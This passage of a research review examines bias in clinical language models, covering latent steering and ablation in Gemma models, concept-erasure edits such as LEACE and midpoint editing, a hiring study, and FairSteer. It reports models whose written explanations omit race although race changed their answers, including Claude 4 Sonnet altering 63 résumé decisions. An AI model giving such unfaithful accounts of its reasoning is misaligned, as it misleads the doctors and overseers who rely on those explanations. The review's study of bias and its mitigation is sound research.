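Because the latent was active on violence, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent, based on the patient's brief hospital course. A model had to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No", and then explain its reasoning. They steered it with a method from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

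```
f_r → f_r + α · f_max

f_r   = strength of the race latent at this token
f_max = strength of the most active latent
α     = steering factor
```

The decoder then rebuilt the activation from the altered list. For comparison, Ahsan and Wallace did the same with a latent for white patients:

| Model | Latent strengthened | Change in share of "Yes" answers | Outputs stating the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
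| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +0.51 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +0.80 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 100% |

With the Black latent strengthened, the 9B model classified at least four in five patients as at risk of belligerence. This is strong evidence that the latent affects the output, but the effect of a patient's race in normal use is probably much smaller. Ahsan and Wallace chose α on 100 other notes by maximising the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how garbled the text is. The changes in the table are therefore close to the largest that this kind of steering could produce in readable text.

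The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. In the middle layers, every latent for "white" also activated on phrases like "white blood cell", so the researchers had to use latents from layers 19 and 31.

A more basic problem is that the steering may have changed more than race. The Black latent also activates on text about gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it could make the model expect violence directly, even if the model did not associate Black patients with violence. The statement of race in the output shows only that the latent includes race, yet Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. For comparison, writing "African-American" into the same 500 notes would have shown how much the answers change when only race differs.

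### Explanations that leave race out

Ahsan and Wallace searched the models' written reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In their example, before steering, the 2B model wrote that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it wrote "African American" and "Yes", then justified the answer by citing the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor reading this would have no reason to think the answer was based on anything but the note.

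An explanation that omits a cause of the answer is called unfaithful. The experiment provides a clear example because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. But the models wrote their reasoning after answering, so the reasoning could not have affected the answer. The result therefore applies to justifications given afterwards, and may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. The search would also miss a coded reference to race.

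Conversely, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model given a patient's demographics may add assumptions about lifestyle, pain or adherence to treatment without changing its final answer. Those assumptions could still affect how a doctor sees the patient.

### Removing the latent from vignettes

To test whether the latent could reduce bias, Ahsan and Wallace first returned to the task that Zack and colleagues had used, writing descriptions of imaginary patients. They chose three conditions that strongly activated the Black latent and generated 500 vignettes for each. They then repeated this with the latent set to zero, and separately with an anti-bias prompt that told the model to avoid demographics reflecting only stereotypes or stigma. These are the shares of vignettes with a Black patient:

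| Condition | Model | Before | Anti-bias prompt | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share by an average of 34 percentage points, about twice as much as the prompt did. A single latent out of 16,384 clearly contributed to the choice of race.

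Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better and give no target. Black people make up about 14% of the US population, so if a condition were three times as common among them as among everyone else, about a third of patients would be Black. By that standard, all three shares were probably still too high after ablation. But if the model exaggerated the share less for some other condition, the same edit could push it too low.

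Nor is it certain that all of the drop came from the latent. Ahsan and Wallace rebuilt the activations after ablating it, and an SAE never rebuilds them perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that this adds about 10% noise at every position in a different kind of clinical model. It avoids the noise by adding only the difference between two reconstructions to the original activation:

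```
x′ = x + (rebuilt with latent off − rebuilt with latent on)
```

If the latent was already off, the bracketed term is zero and nothing changes. The same work also ablates equal numbers of randomly chosen latents as a control. Rebuilding the vignette activations with no latent ablated would have shown how much of the change was noise.

### The patient notes and Q-Pain

Ahsan and Wallace next used real notes to ask whether a patient was at risk of each of the same three conditions. They chose hospital courses that did not already settle the question. For cocaine abuse, they used male patients' notes that contained the word "cocaine" but not "cocaine abuse". For the other two conditions, they used pregnant patients' notes that did not mention hypertension or fibroids. They then made two versions of each note, inserting "African-American" in one and the equivalent for a white patient in the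 other.

They also used *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021), a set of 55 vignettes about relieving acute and chronic pain, with and without cancer, and pain after surgery. In 50 of them, the patient should receive the drug in question regardless of race or gender. The other five, where the answer is "No", serve as examples in the prompt. A clinician with four years of experience designed the vignettes, and two internists found a random selection of them credible and complete.

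Logé and colleagues used almost only "Yes" cases because they wanted to detect unjust denial of treatment. They also found "No" cases hard to write, since pain has no objective measure. A model that offers opioids to everyone therefore gets a perfect score. In their own test, the text stated the patient's race and gender, and the first name also suggested them. GPT-3 gave "No" an average probability of 24.8% for white men and 26.6% for Black women, a small but statistically significant difference.

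Ahsan and Wallace turned the 50 cases into 100 pairs, each with one Black and one white patient. They dropped the question about dose, so the test could not detect a bias towards smaller doses for one group.

For all of these tasks, they ablated a set of latents related to race or ethnicity, not just the Black latent. They used the rewritten descriptions to find every such latent and checked the list by hand, which left seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B. The group gap below is the logit difference for Black patients minus that for white patients, and FLDD is the fractional fall in the logit difference after ablation.

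| Task | Model | Cases | Group gap before | FLDD | Change in gap after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | +0.15 | 0.8% | none |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | +0.18 | 1.1% | smaller by 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | +0.51 | 2.9% | smaller by 0.05 |
| Q-Pain | 2B | 100 | +0.17 | 0.01% | none |
| Q-Pain | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 0.3% | none |

All five gaps were statistically significant before the ablation. On Q-Pain, the 2B model was more likely to offer pain relief to Black patients and the 9B model was less likely to. The largest gap, 0.51, multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 62%.

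On notes, ablating the race latents left most of the gap in place in all five tasks. An anti-bias prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race had done worse than ablation on vignettes, but it did better here, narrowing the gap in four tasks. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more inclined to answer "Yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace also estimated how much each race latent contributed to the answer. They used gradients to approximate the effect of removing it, summed over every token, and the largest effect was only about 0.07. These results suggest that a race latent can be active with almost no influence on the answer, and that race can influence the answer by other routes. An active latent does show that the model has encoded something related to race, but it is weaker evidence that race is informing the output, which is how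 Ahsan proposes using it in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*.

It is also unclear whether the gap should be zero for the two pregnancy tasks. Ahsan and Wallace wanted the models to look for evidence in each patient's history rather than apply population statistics. But the prompt asked whether the patient was "at risk", and both conditions are more common in Black women. If fibroids were more than 1.7 times as common in Black women, a pure risk prediction could justify a gap of 0.51 or more. Asking whether the note contains evidence of fibroids would have matched Ahsan and Wallace's intention better.

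### Entanglement and the dilemma it creates

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model represents race in one place when the task is simple, so a single latent can control it. In a real note, race may be more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts.

If race is dispersed over many latents, that would explain why ablating seven or nine of them changed little. If race is also entangled with clinical information in those latents, ablating them should damage the model's clinical answers, but Ahsan and Wallace did not measure whether it did. Such entanglement would make the obvious remedy, ablating more latents, dangerous.

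If a young man with chest pain has used cocaine, the model needs to register this because cocaine can cause a heart attack. But the Black latent is active on "cocaine" as well as on "African-American", so setting it to zero throughout the note removes part of the model's response to both. Setting it to zero only where the note states his race would preserve the response to "cocaine", but that word would still activate the latent and could push the model towards treating him as Black.

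Leaving the latent alone keeps the bias, but removing it may lose a real risk factor. Someone would have to decide whether each clinical latent was a proxy for race. Ahsan and Wallace point out that this defeats the purpose of an interpretability tool, which was to make such proxies visible.

The best evidence on whether an edit can separate legitimate uses of demographics from stereotypes comes from outside medicine. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used the same 9B model and SAEs from the same collection. They gave the model lists of names and occupations and asked it to assign a race or gender to each. Recognising that a name is common in one group is a legitimate use, while assigning a race to "engineer" is a stereotype. They measured bias as the distance from an equal split between the groups.

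For race, Shan and Mueller's best ablation reduced bias by 34.2% and the accuracy of name recognition by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. Ablating one other set of latents lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced bias, and ablating another increased racial bias by more than 95%. Even the best set made the assignments for janitors and carpenters more uneven, though it improved those for engineers. Shan and Mueller conclude that racial bias is deeply entangled with the recognition of race, and that gender bias is much less entangled with the recognition of gender. The ablations partly separated bias from recognition, but the task involved no clinical facts that ablation might have removed.

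### Other reasons why the ablation may have failed

Ahsan and Wallace may have chosen the wrong latents. They selected latents by the text that activates them, but Arad and colleagues found that latents that respond clearly to an input seldom have a clear effect on the output. Latents that respond clearly to the input are mostly in early layers, and those that clearly affect the output are mostly in late layers. The middle layers score low on both measures. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, their steering score for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the layer that Ahsan and Wallace used, rose from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with 1.075 for prompting on the same benchmark.

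The belligerence test shows that the Black latent can affect the output when a researcher turns it up, so this objection applies less to it than to the other latents. Shan and Mueller chose their latents by estimated effect on the answer, up to 100 per layer. Many of the most influential ones responded to formal or technical language and had no visible connection to race, so a search for labels that mention ethnicity would have missed them. However, latents for technical language are among the last that anyone would want to switch off when a model is processing hospital notes.

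The autoencoder may also have split the concept too finely. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting only the highest-scoring latents is not the best strategy, and that adding related latents split off from the same concept can help.

Some of the relevant information may not be in any latent. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these explained 15 to 20% more of the variation in the model's activations on medical text than the Gemma Scope SAEs did. The part of the activations that Gemma Scope failed to reconstruct also had more regular structure, which suggests that Gemma Scope was missing learnable medical concepts. If Ahsan and Wallace kept the unreconstructed part when they ablated the latents, any racial information in it survived. They probably either kept it or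 put the original run through the SAE too, because reconstruction error would otherwise have changed the answers by more than the 0.01% they report for one task. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not look for race, and exam questions differ from hospital notes.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Steering the model with the average difference between the two groups' activations could reverse its decisions, but they found no latent for race in newer SAEs at four layers. They suggest that race is spread over many latents or that SAEs with about 16,000 latents are too narrow to isolate it. Ahsan and Wallace did find race latents with SAEs of the same width, perhaps because some of their notes state race explicitly, while the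 mortgage applications indicated it only through names.

A mismatch between the SAEs and the models is less likely to be the cause. Google's researchers had trained these SAEs on the base models, before instruction tuning. When Lieberum and colleagues applied them to the instruction-tuned 9B model, they disturbed its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model did. They also reconstructed its activations less accurately, possibly because instruction tuning adds some new features. Repeating the fibroid and Q-Pain tests with an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model would be easy, since Gemma Scope includes one of the same width at layer 20.

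The layer where ablation starts could matter more. In OLMo-7B, Ahsan and colleagues had found that patching race worked at layer 4 as well as around layers 18 to 20. If Gemma also uses race early, race may already have affected how it processes the symptoms before the ablation starts at layer 12. Ahsan and Wallace got almost identical results when they ablated race latents in five layers at once, but these were the middle layer and the four after it. No one has tested ablating race latents in the earlier layers.

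The choice of measure explains only a little of the failure. An edit can have a high FLDD without changing the gap between groups, or close the gap with a very small FLDD. For example, if the logit difference were 5.00 for Black patients and 4.82 for white patients, lowering the first to 4.82 would close the gap with an FLDD of only 3.6% for Black patients and zero for white patients. The ablation reduced the gap by about 10% for fibroids and 17% for gestational hypertension, well above the FLDDs of 2.9% and 1.1%, but most of the bias remained.

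The most likely of these explanations seems to be that race reaches the answer through latents without racial labels, or before layer 12. In either case, strengthening the Black latent could change the output, but removing it would help little. The results also fit the argument of *Position* (2025) that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Race was known in advance, and a prompt handled it better. The SAE helped the researchers find the link to incarceration and gunshot wounds, which they had not specified.

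### How far the results reach

The edits cover two small models from 2024, both from the same family. The similar latent in gpt-oss-20b suggests that the associations are more widespread, but Ahsan and Wallace report no steering or ablation results for that model. All the notes come from MIMIC, which covers one hospital. The comparisons include only Black and white patients because the dataset has too few notes from other groups. A latent for Hispanic or Asian patients might behave differently.

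The clinical tests also contain only items that Ahsan and Wallace intended to have the same correct answer whatever the patient's race, so they could not have shown whether the ablation removed information that a doctor needs.

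## Neutralising a demographic direction, and what a global edit costs in medicine

Switching off latents with racial labels left most of the gap between Black and white patients in place. A broader edit acts on a whole direction in activation space. If a model represents a patient's sex along one line, a researcher can move every patient to the same point on that line, and any later computation that depends only on that position will treat women and men alike. This has worked well for hiring decisions, but in medicine it also affects questions where a patient's sex should influence the answer.

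### Adding, projecting out and moving to the midpoint

With d again the direction from "male" to "female", and m_F and m_M the average activations for notes about women and men, the three edits compare as follows:

```
add:          x′ = x + αd
project out:  x′ = x − (d·x)d
midpoint:     x′ = x − (d·x − b)d,   b = ½(d·m_F + d·m_M)
```

Suppose women average 5 along d and men average 1. Adding −2d moves the averages to 3 and −1, so the gap is still 4. Adding the same amount to everyone can push a model towards one answer, but it doesn't change the difference between the groups.

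Projecting out the sex direction sets every patient's value along it to 0. This closes the gap between men and women, but 0 lies outside both groups, further towards the male end than the average man. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that this method treats zero as neutral without justification, since typical activations are often far from zero.

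The midpoint edit sets every patient to 3. It is one setting of affine concept editing, the method that Marshall and colleagues propose ("affine" means that the formula includes a constant). When d points along the difference between the two averages, the general form is:

```
x′ = x − (d·x)d + (d·m_M)d + α(m_F − m_M)
```

Setting α = 0 moves every patient to the male average of 1, α = 1 moves them to the female average of 5, and α = ½ moves them to the midpoint of 3. The midpoint may not be a natural value either. If nearly all women are close to 5 and nearly all men close to 1, few real notes produce a 3, and the rest of the model may handle it badly.

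How much an edit changes an answer depends on how heavily the question weights the direction. Suppose a question where sex is irrelevant weights it by 0.1, which produces a group gap of 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 logits. A question where sex is relevant weights it by 1, for a gap of 4 logits. If the rest of the case contributes −0.3 logits to the first answer and −3 to the second, the logit differences and the probabilities of "yes" are:

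| Question | Women before | Men before | Everyone, projected out | Everyone, at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex irrelevant (weight 0.1) | 0.2 (55%) | −0.2 (45%) | −0.3 (43%) | 0 (50%) |
| Sex relevant (weight 1) | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) | −3 (5%) | 0 (50%) |

Both edits remove the unwanted gap of 0.4, but they also remove the correct gap of 4. Projecting out the direction also makes "yes" unlikely for everyone on the relevant question, including the women for whom "yes" was the right answer.

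A weaker edit would not solve the problem. Moving each patient halfway to the midpoint leaves an irrelevant gap of 0.2 and a relevant gap of 2, and the relevant gap remains ten times the irrelevant one at any partial strength. If d were the model's only source of information about sex, a complete edit would make the model fail every dependence item, because it would give the same answer to both versions of the case.

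### A short history of concept erasure

Affine editing grew out of concept erasure, which aims to make an attribute undetectable in a model's internal vectors. One early approach was adversarial training. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT, an early language model that turns text into vectors rather than writing replies. While BERT trained on MIMIC-III notes, a second network tried to predict each patient's gender from the vectors, and BERT learned to make that prediction fail.

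The second network did fail to predict gender, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover it, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.917 for the ordinary model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also trained predictors for 57 clinical tasks, such as predicting death in hospital. The number of tasks where recall (the share of true cases a model finds) differed significantly between men and women fell only from 13 to 9. Clinical accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence that erasing gender is harmless, because most of the information about gender remained.

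Later work mostly aimed only to stop linear classifiers from detecting the attribute. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it relies on, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information.

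*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a better choice of direction makes the repetition unnecessary. Removing the difference between the two group averages in a single projection protected the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by how many of their nearest neighbours randomly chosen words kept.

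*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, supplied an exact formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it in this form:

```
x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

μ = average activation
Σ = covariance matrix of the activations
P = projection onto the attribute's direction after rescaling
```

From right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, isolates the part that carries the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x makes the two groups' averages identical. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Of all affine edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least.

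*MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a direction is a special case of LEACE, valid when the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Marshall and colleagues' objection to setting the component to zero is, in effect, that real activations often don't average zero.

### The strongest result comes from hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They changed the names and pronouns in real résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results are averages over the four.

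With short prompts, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The bias persisted in the commercial models after they deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

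Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic differed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit to four open models:

1. They ran short synthetic descriptions of people from each group through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens, separately for each layer.
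2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one.
3. They computed the midpoint between the two groups along this direction.
4. While the model processed a résumé, they moved the activation of every token at every layer to the midpoint, for both race and gender.

The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from synthetic text, so the edit had not been fitted to the résumés or company descriptions. It also worked on anonymised résumés where the only clue to race was an alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution. This generalisation is impressive because learned race subspaces had transferred poorly between prompts in earlier work.

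Karvonen and Marks first tried projecting out the directions. In early trials, this worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but it damaged the two Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. This may be because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large, and setting values to zero is a drastic change when they are typically far from it.

Even a small edit can impair many of a model's abilities if it changes the wrong neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, searched Llama-7B for neurons that contributed to gendered predictions. Some of these neurons also supported the model's general abilities. Setting two of them to zero cut accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%.

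To check for such damage, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also report the average interview rate in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
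| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss on MMLU was below half a point for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Each résumé had matched versions for the two groups. If the groups' interview rates differed by 12 points, bringing both to any value in between would change the average by at most 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5 points. The edit evidently also made this model more likely to recommend interviews regardless of group. A similar shift in a hospital could send many more patients of both sexes for treatment, and a measure of the gap between the sexes would not reveal it.

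### Why the success does not carry over directly

Whether to interview someone for an IT job should not depend on their race or gender, so every question in this experiment was an invariance item. A global edit, which acts on every prompt regardless of the question, suits that task and should block the attribute as completely as possible.

Clinicians also ask questions whose answers depend on sex, such as how to read a troponin result, and blocking the model's use of sex would make those answers less accurate. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which left the model few ways to use race or gender. This probably helps explain their success, but it would also make the same edit risky in medicine.

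Zhang, Lu and colleagues argued in 2020 that if a model's vectors contain no information about a group, its predictions must satisfy demographic parity, which they consider a problematic goal in healthcare. An edit would also remove some accurate associations. According to *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, models trained on biomedical text capture sex and ethnic differences in disease better than general models do.

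A direction derived from real notes would also carry clinical information. In notes from two hospitals, Adam and colleagues found that the words that best predicted that a patient was Black included "sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension). A race direction from such notes would partly represent these diseases, and moving every patient to the midpoint could obscure which patients have them. Synthetic texts that differ only in the demographic, like those Karvonen and Marks used, should give a cleaner direction. But even a clean direction for sex carries information needed to answer a question about troponin.

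MMLU is not designed to detect this kind of loss. It includes medical questions, but it does not pair female and male versions of the same case that have different correct answers. It also has about 14,000 questions, so an edit could make a model get 50 sex-dependent ones wrong and lower its score by less than 0.4 points. Gemma-2 27B lost slightly more than that, and the score alone does not show which questions it got wrong.

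### When the attribute and the diagnosis are linked

He and colleagues prove that global erasure runs into a conflict whenever an attribute and a diagnosis are associated. Suppose a model computes a disease score that is k points higher, on average, for sick patients than for healthy ones, in both groups. A group's average score is then its healthy members' average plus k times the prevalence of the disease. Linear erasure forces the two groups' averages to be equal, so:

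```
h₁ − h₂ = −(p₁ − p₂) × k

h = average score of a group's healthy members
p = prevalence of the disease in the group
```

If the disease is more common in the first group, its members must receive lower scores than members of the second group with the same disease status, unless k is zero, in which case the score no longer detects the disease. Global erasure therefore forces a linear score to compensate for a real difference in prevalence, which goes further than ignoring the attribute.

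The size of this effect depends on the difference in prevalence. If a disease affects 3% of one group and 1% of the other, the forced shift is only 2% of k, and the model can still rank patients by risk almost as well as before. But it would lose the 1.1-logit gap between the groups that the prevalence figures justify.

To see what happens when the association is strong, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. The researchers converted each image to a vector, applied LEACE to remove information about the tube, and trained new classifiers on the result:

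| Measure (AUROC) | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detection of pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Nonlinear detection of pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Detection of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

The linear classifier lost much of its ability to detect pneumothorax, yet the tube remained fairly easy to detect. Erasing the tube attribute separately within each diagnosis group hid the tube about as well and kept linear detection of pneumothorax at 0.865. Much of the loss therefore came from removing the association between the tube and the diagnosis.

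A language model edited while it runs could lose more than the 0.021 that the nonlinear classifier lost, even though both are nonlinear. He and colleagues trained the classifier on the erased vectors, so it could learn to use whatever information was left. The language model keeps its old weights and can't adapt in this way. The experiment was also about images and chest tubes, so the figures may not carry over to text, sex or race.

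Failing to predict the attribute after an edit is weak evidence that the information is gone. The method in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) reduced the AUC for predicting sex from chest X-ray vectors from 0.979 to 0.507, about chance. When He and colleagues tried this method on the chest tubes, a nonlinear classifier given the diagnosis detected the tube better than it had from the original vectors, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model. The method changes the vectors of patients with a tube by a fixed amount, part of which reflects the disease. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier can use that change to identify who had a tube.

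Another option is to remove the attribute while preserving the linear relationship between the activations and one chosen label, using the edit derived in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). This could suit a model that only predicts, say, readmission. A general clinical model answers many questions, and someone would have to decide which to protect. The method also requires the label to vary along a different direction from the attribute, so it can't preserve an answer that depends on sex itself.

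### The missing measurement

The closest measurement in a medical language model comes from Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*. They trained a very small BERT model on abstracts of clinical trials and used it to represent diagnoses and drugs in MIMIC-III records. To remove gender, they ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection using the 2,500 most "feminine" and 2,500 most "masculine" disease and drug terms, judged by their relation to "he" and "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two sets apart fell from 93% to 37%.

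The edited model was worse at predicting how long patients would stay in hospital and whether they would return to intensive care. On length of stay, it did worse than a BERT model with no medical training. Agmon and colleagues conclude that removing gender is unsuitable for medical models because gender carries valuable clinical information.

The result fits that conclusion but does not establish it. Each round of projection removes one direction, so the edit may have removed up to 35 of the vectors' 128 dimensions. That could harm the predictions whatever those directions represented, and Agmon and colleagues do not report a comparison with removing 35 random directions. A single projection along the difference in averages might have done much less damage. The predictors also received the patient's demographics separately, including gender, so the drop in performance more likely reflects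 damage to the representations of diseases and drugs than the loss of gender information.

No published study appears to have measured how many correct sex-dependent answers a medical language model loses after a global edit. A fairly simple experiment would be to apply Karvonen and Marks's edit to an open model and test it on questions whose correct answer depends on the patient's sex, such as how to interpret troponin results near the male and female limits. Researchers would also need to edit random directions of the same number and size, to separate the effect of losing information about sex from general damage to the model.

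## Correcting only the cases where the demographic should not count

A global edit treats a question about pain relief and a question about troponin in the same way. A selective correction acts only when some condition holds, so a model could ignore a patient's sex for one question and use it for the next. Researchers have proposed four kinds of condition:

| What switches the correction on | What decides that the demographic is irrelevant | Main risk |
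|---|---|---|
| Type of task | A person, who lists the tasks in advance | One task can include both kinds of question |
| Detector of biased activations | Labelled examples of biased answers | A correct answer that depends on sex can look biased |
| Model's preference at each layer | Nothing, so a person has to choose suitable questions first | It can change a correct answer |
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | The model's judgment is unstable |

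A switch that decides when to apply the edit can help even if it makes some mistakes. In the invented scorecard, the edit fixed 22 invariance items and broke 31 dependence items. Suppose the switch applied the edit to 90% of the invariance items and, by mistake, to 10% of the dependence items. If the switch's mistakes were unrelated to which items the edit fixes or breaks, about 20 of the fixes would remain and only about three dependence items would break.

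### Switching by type of task

The simplest switch turns the edit on or off according to which tool sent the request. Hospital software usually records this already. The software could turn on a race edit for billing requests to check whether a note documents sarcoidosis, and leave it off for requests from another tool for a differential diagnosis. Clinicians would decide in advance which tools turn the edit on. This switch needs no access to the model's internal workings beyond the edit itself.

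Such a list is only as precise as the tools are. Users can ask a chat tool anything, and a model writing a single discharge summary may have to both interpret a troponin result and describe a patient's pain.

*Conditional activation steering* can recognise the type of request from the activations instead. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced it to make a model refuse some requests and answer others. It uses two vectors, a condition vector c and a behaviour vector v:

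```
h′ = h + αv   if h is similar enough to its projection onto c
h′ = h        otherwise
```

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless questions too. When the vector is added only to prompts that meet a condition, the model still answers a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro.

For clinical use, a researcher could derive c from questions clinicians had labelled as independent of sex, and replace αv with an edit that neutralises sex. But c might represent a question's topic rather than whether its answer depends on sex. If most of the sex-dependent examples came from cardiology, the switch might leave troponin questions unedited but apply the edit to questions about haemoglobin, whose normal range also differs between women and men.

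*GAPS* (2026) applies the switch separately to each number in the activation. It changes a number only if that number distinguishes the unwanted concept from the wanted one, and only while its current value looks more like the unwanted concept. This should disturb the model less, but it does not detect whether sex is medically relevant. A switch that turns on when the model represents "female" will also turn on when a doctor asks about a woman's troponin, where her sex may affect how the result should be read.

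### FairSteer and the detection of biased answers

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to predict when a model is about to give a stereotyped answer, mostly using examples from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about pairs of people. One question describes a meeting between a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The answer isn't in the text, so the correct choice is "Not enough information", and choosing the 58-year-old counts as biased.

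The method has three steps:

1. Li and colleagues record the activation a of the prompt's last token at a middle layer and train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate biased from unbiased answers. They add general-knowledge questions, all labelled unbiased, so that the probe does not learn quirks of BBQ.
2. They take 110 BBQ questions, attach a biased answer and an unbiased answer to each, and average the difference between the two activations. This gives a vector v that points from biased to unbiased. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake.)
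3. When the model answers a new question, they add v only if the probe detects bias:

```
p  = σ(w·a + b)     probability that the answer is unbiased
a′ = a + v          if p < 0.5
a′ = a              otherwise

σ = function that converts any number to a probability
w, b = weights learned by the probe
```

Li and colleagues also tested the vector without the detector. These are the percentages of BBQ questions that each model answered correctly:

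| Model | No edit | Vector always added | Vector added when the probe detects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7 | 55.5 | 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

Adding the vector to every question made three of the six models less accurate, while adding it only to selected questions improved all six. The losses probably occurred because the vector pushes the model towards "Not enough information", which is wrong whenever the text contains the answer. The full method lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by at most 0.4 points.

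The gain on BBQ is probably overstated. The probe's data included 58,492 BBQ examples, the same number as in the whole benchmark, so the probe was probably trained on many of the test questions. The results on UnQover, a separate set of questions, are better evidence. All six models improved on it, with Llama-3 8B rising from 20.8% to 58.0%.

FairSteer learns what counts as bias from the labels in its training data, and BBQ has no medical cases in which sex should change the answer. A probe that detected any influence of sex would also trigger the correction on a correct troponin answer that depends on sex, and could make that answer wrong. A clinical version would need many labelled examples of both justified and unjustified uses of demographics.

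It would also need examples for each demographic. Probes trained on one BBQ category, such as age, were more than 90% accurate on that category but less than 80% accurate on others. A probe trained on all the categories was more than 90% accurate on each.

### Trajectory-Guided Steering

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) introduced a method that needs neither examples of bias nor information about which demographic is causing the errors. Despite its name, the method adjusts the logits of the possible answers and does not change the activations.

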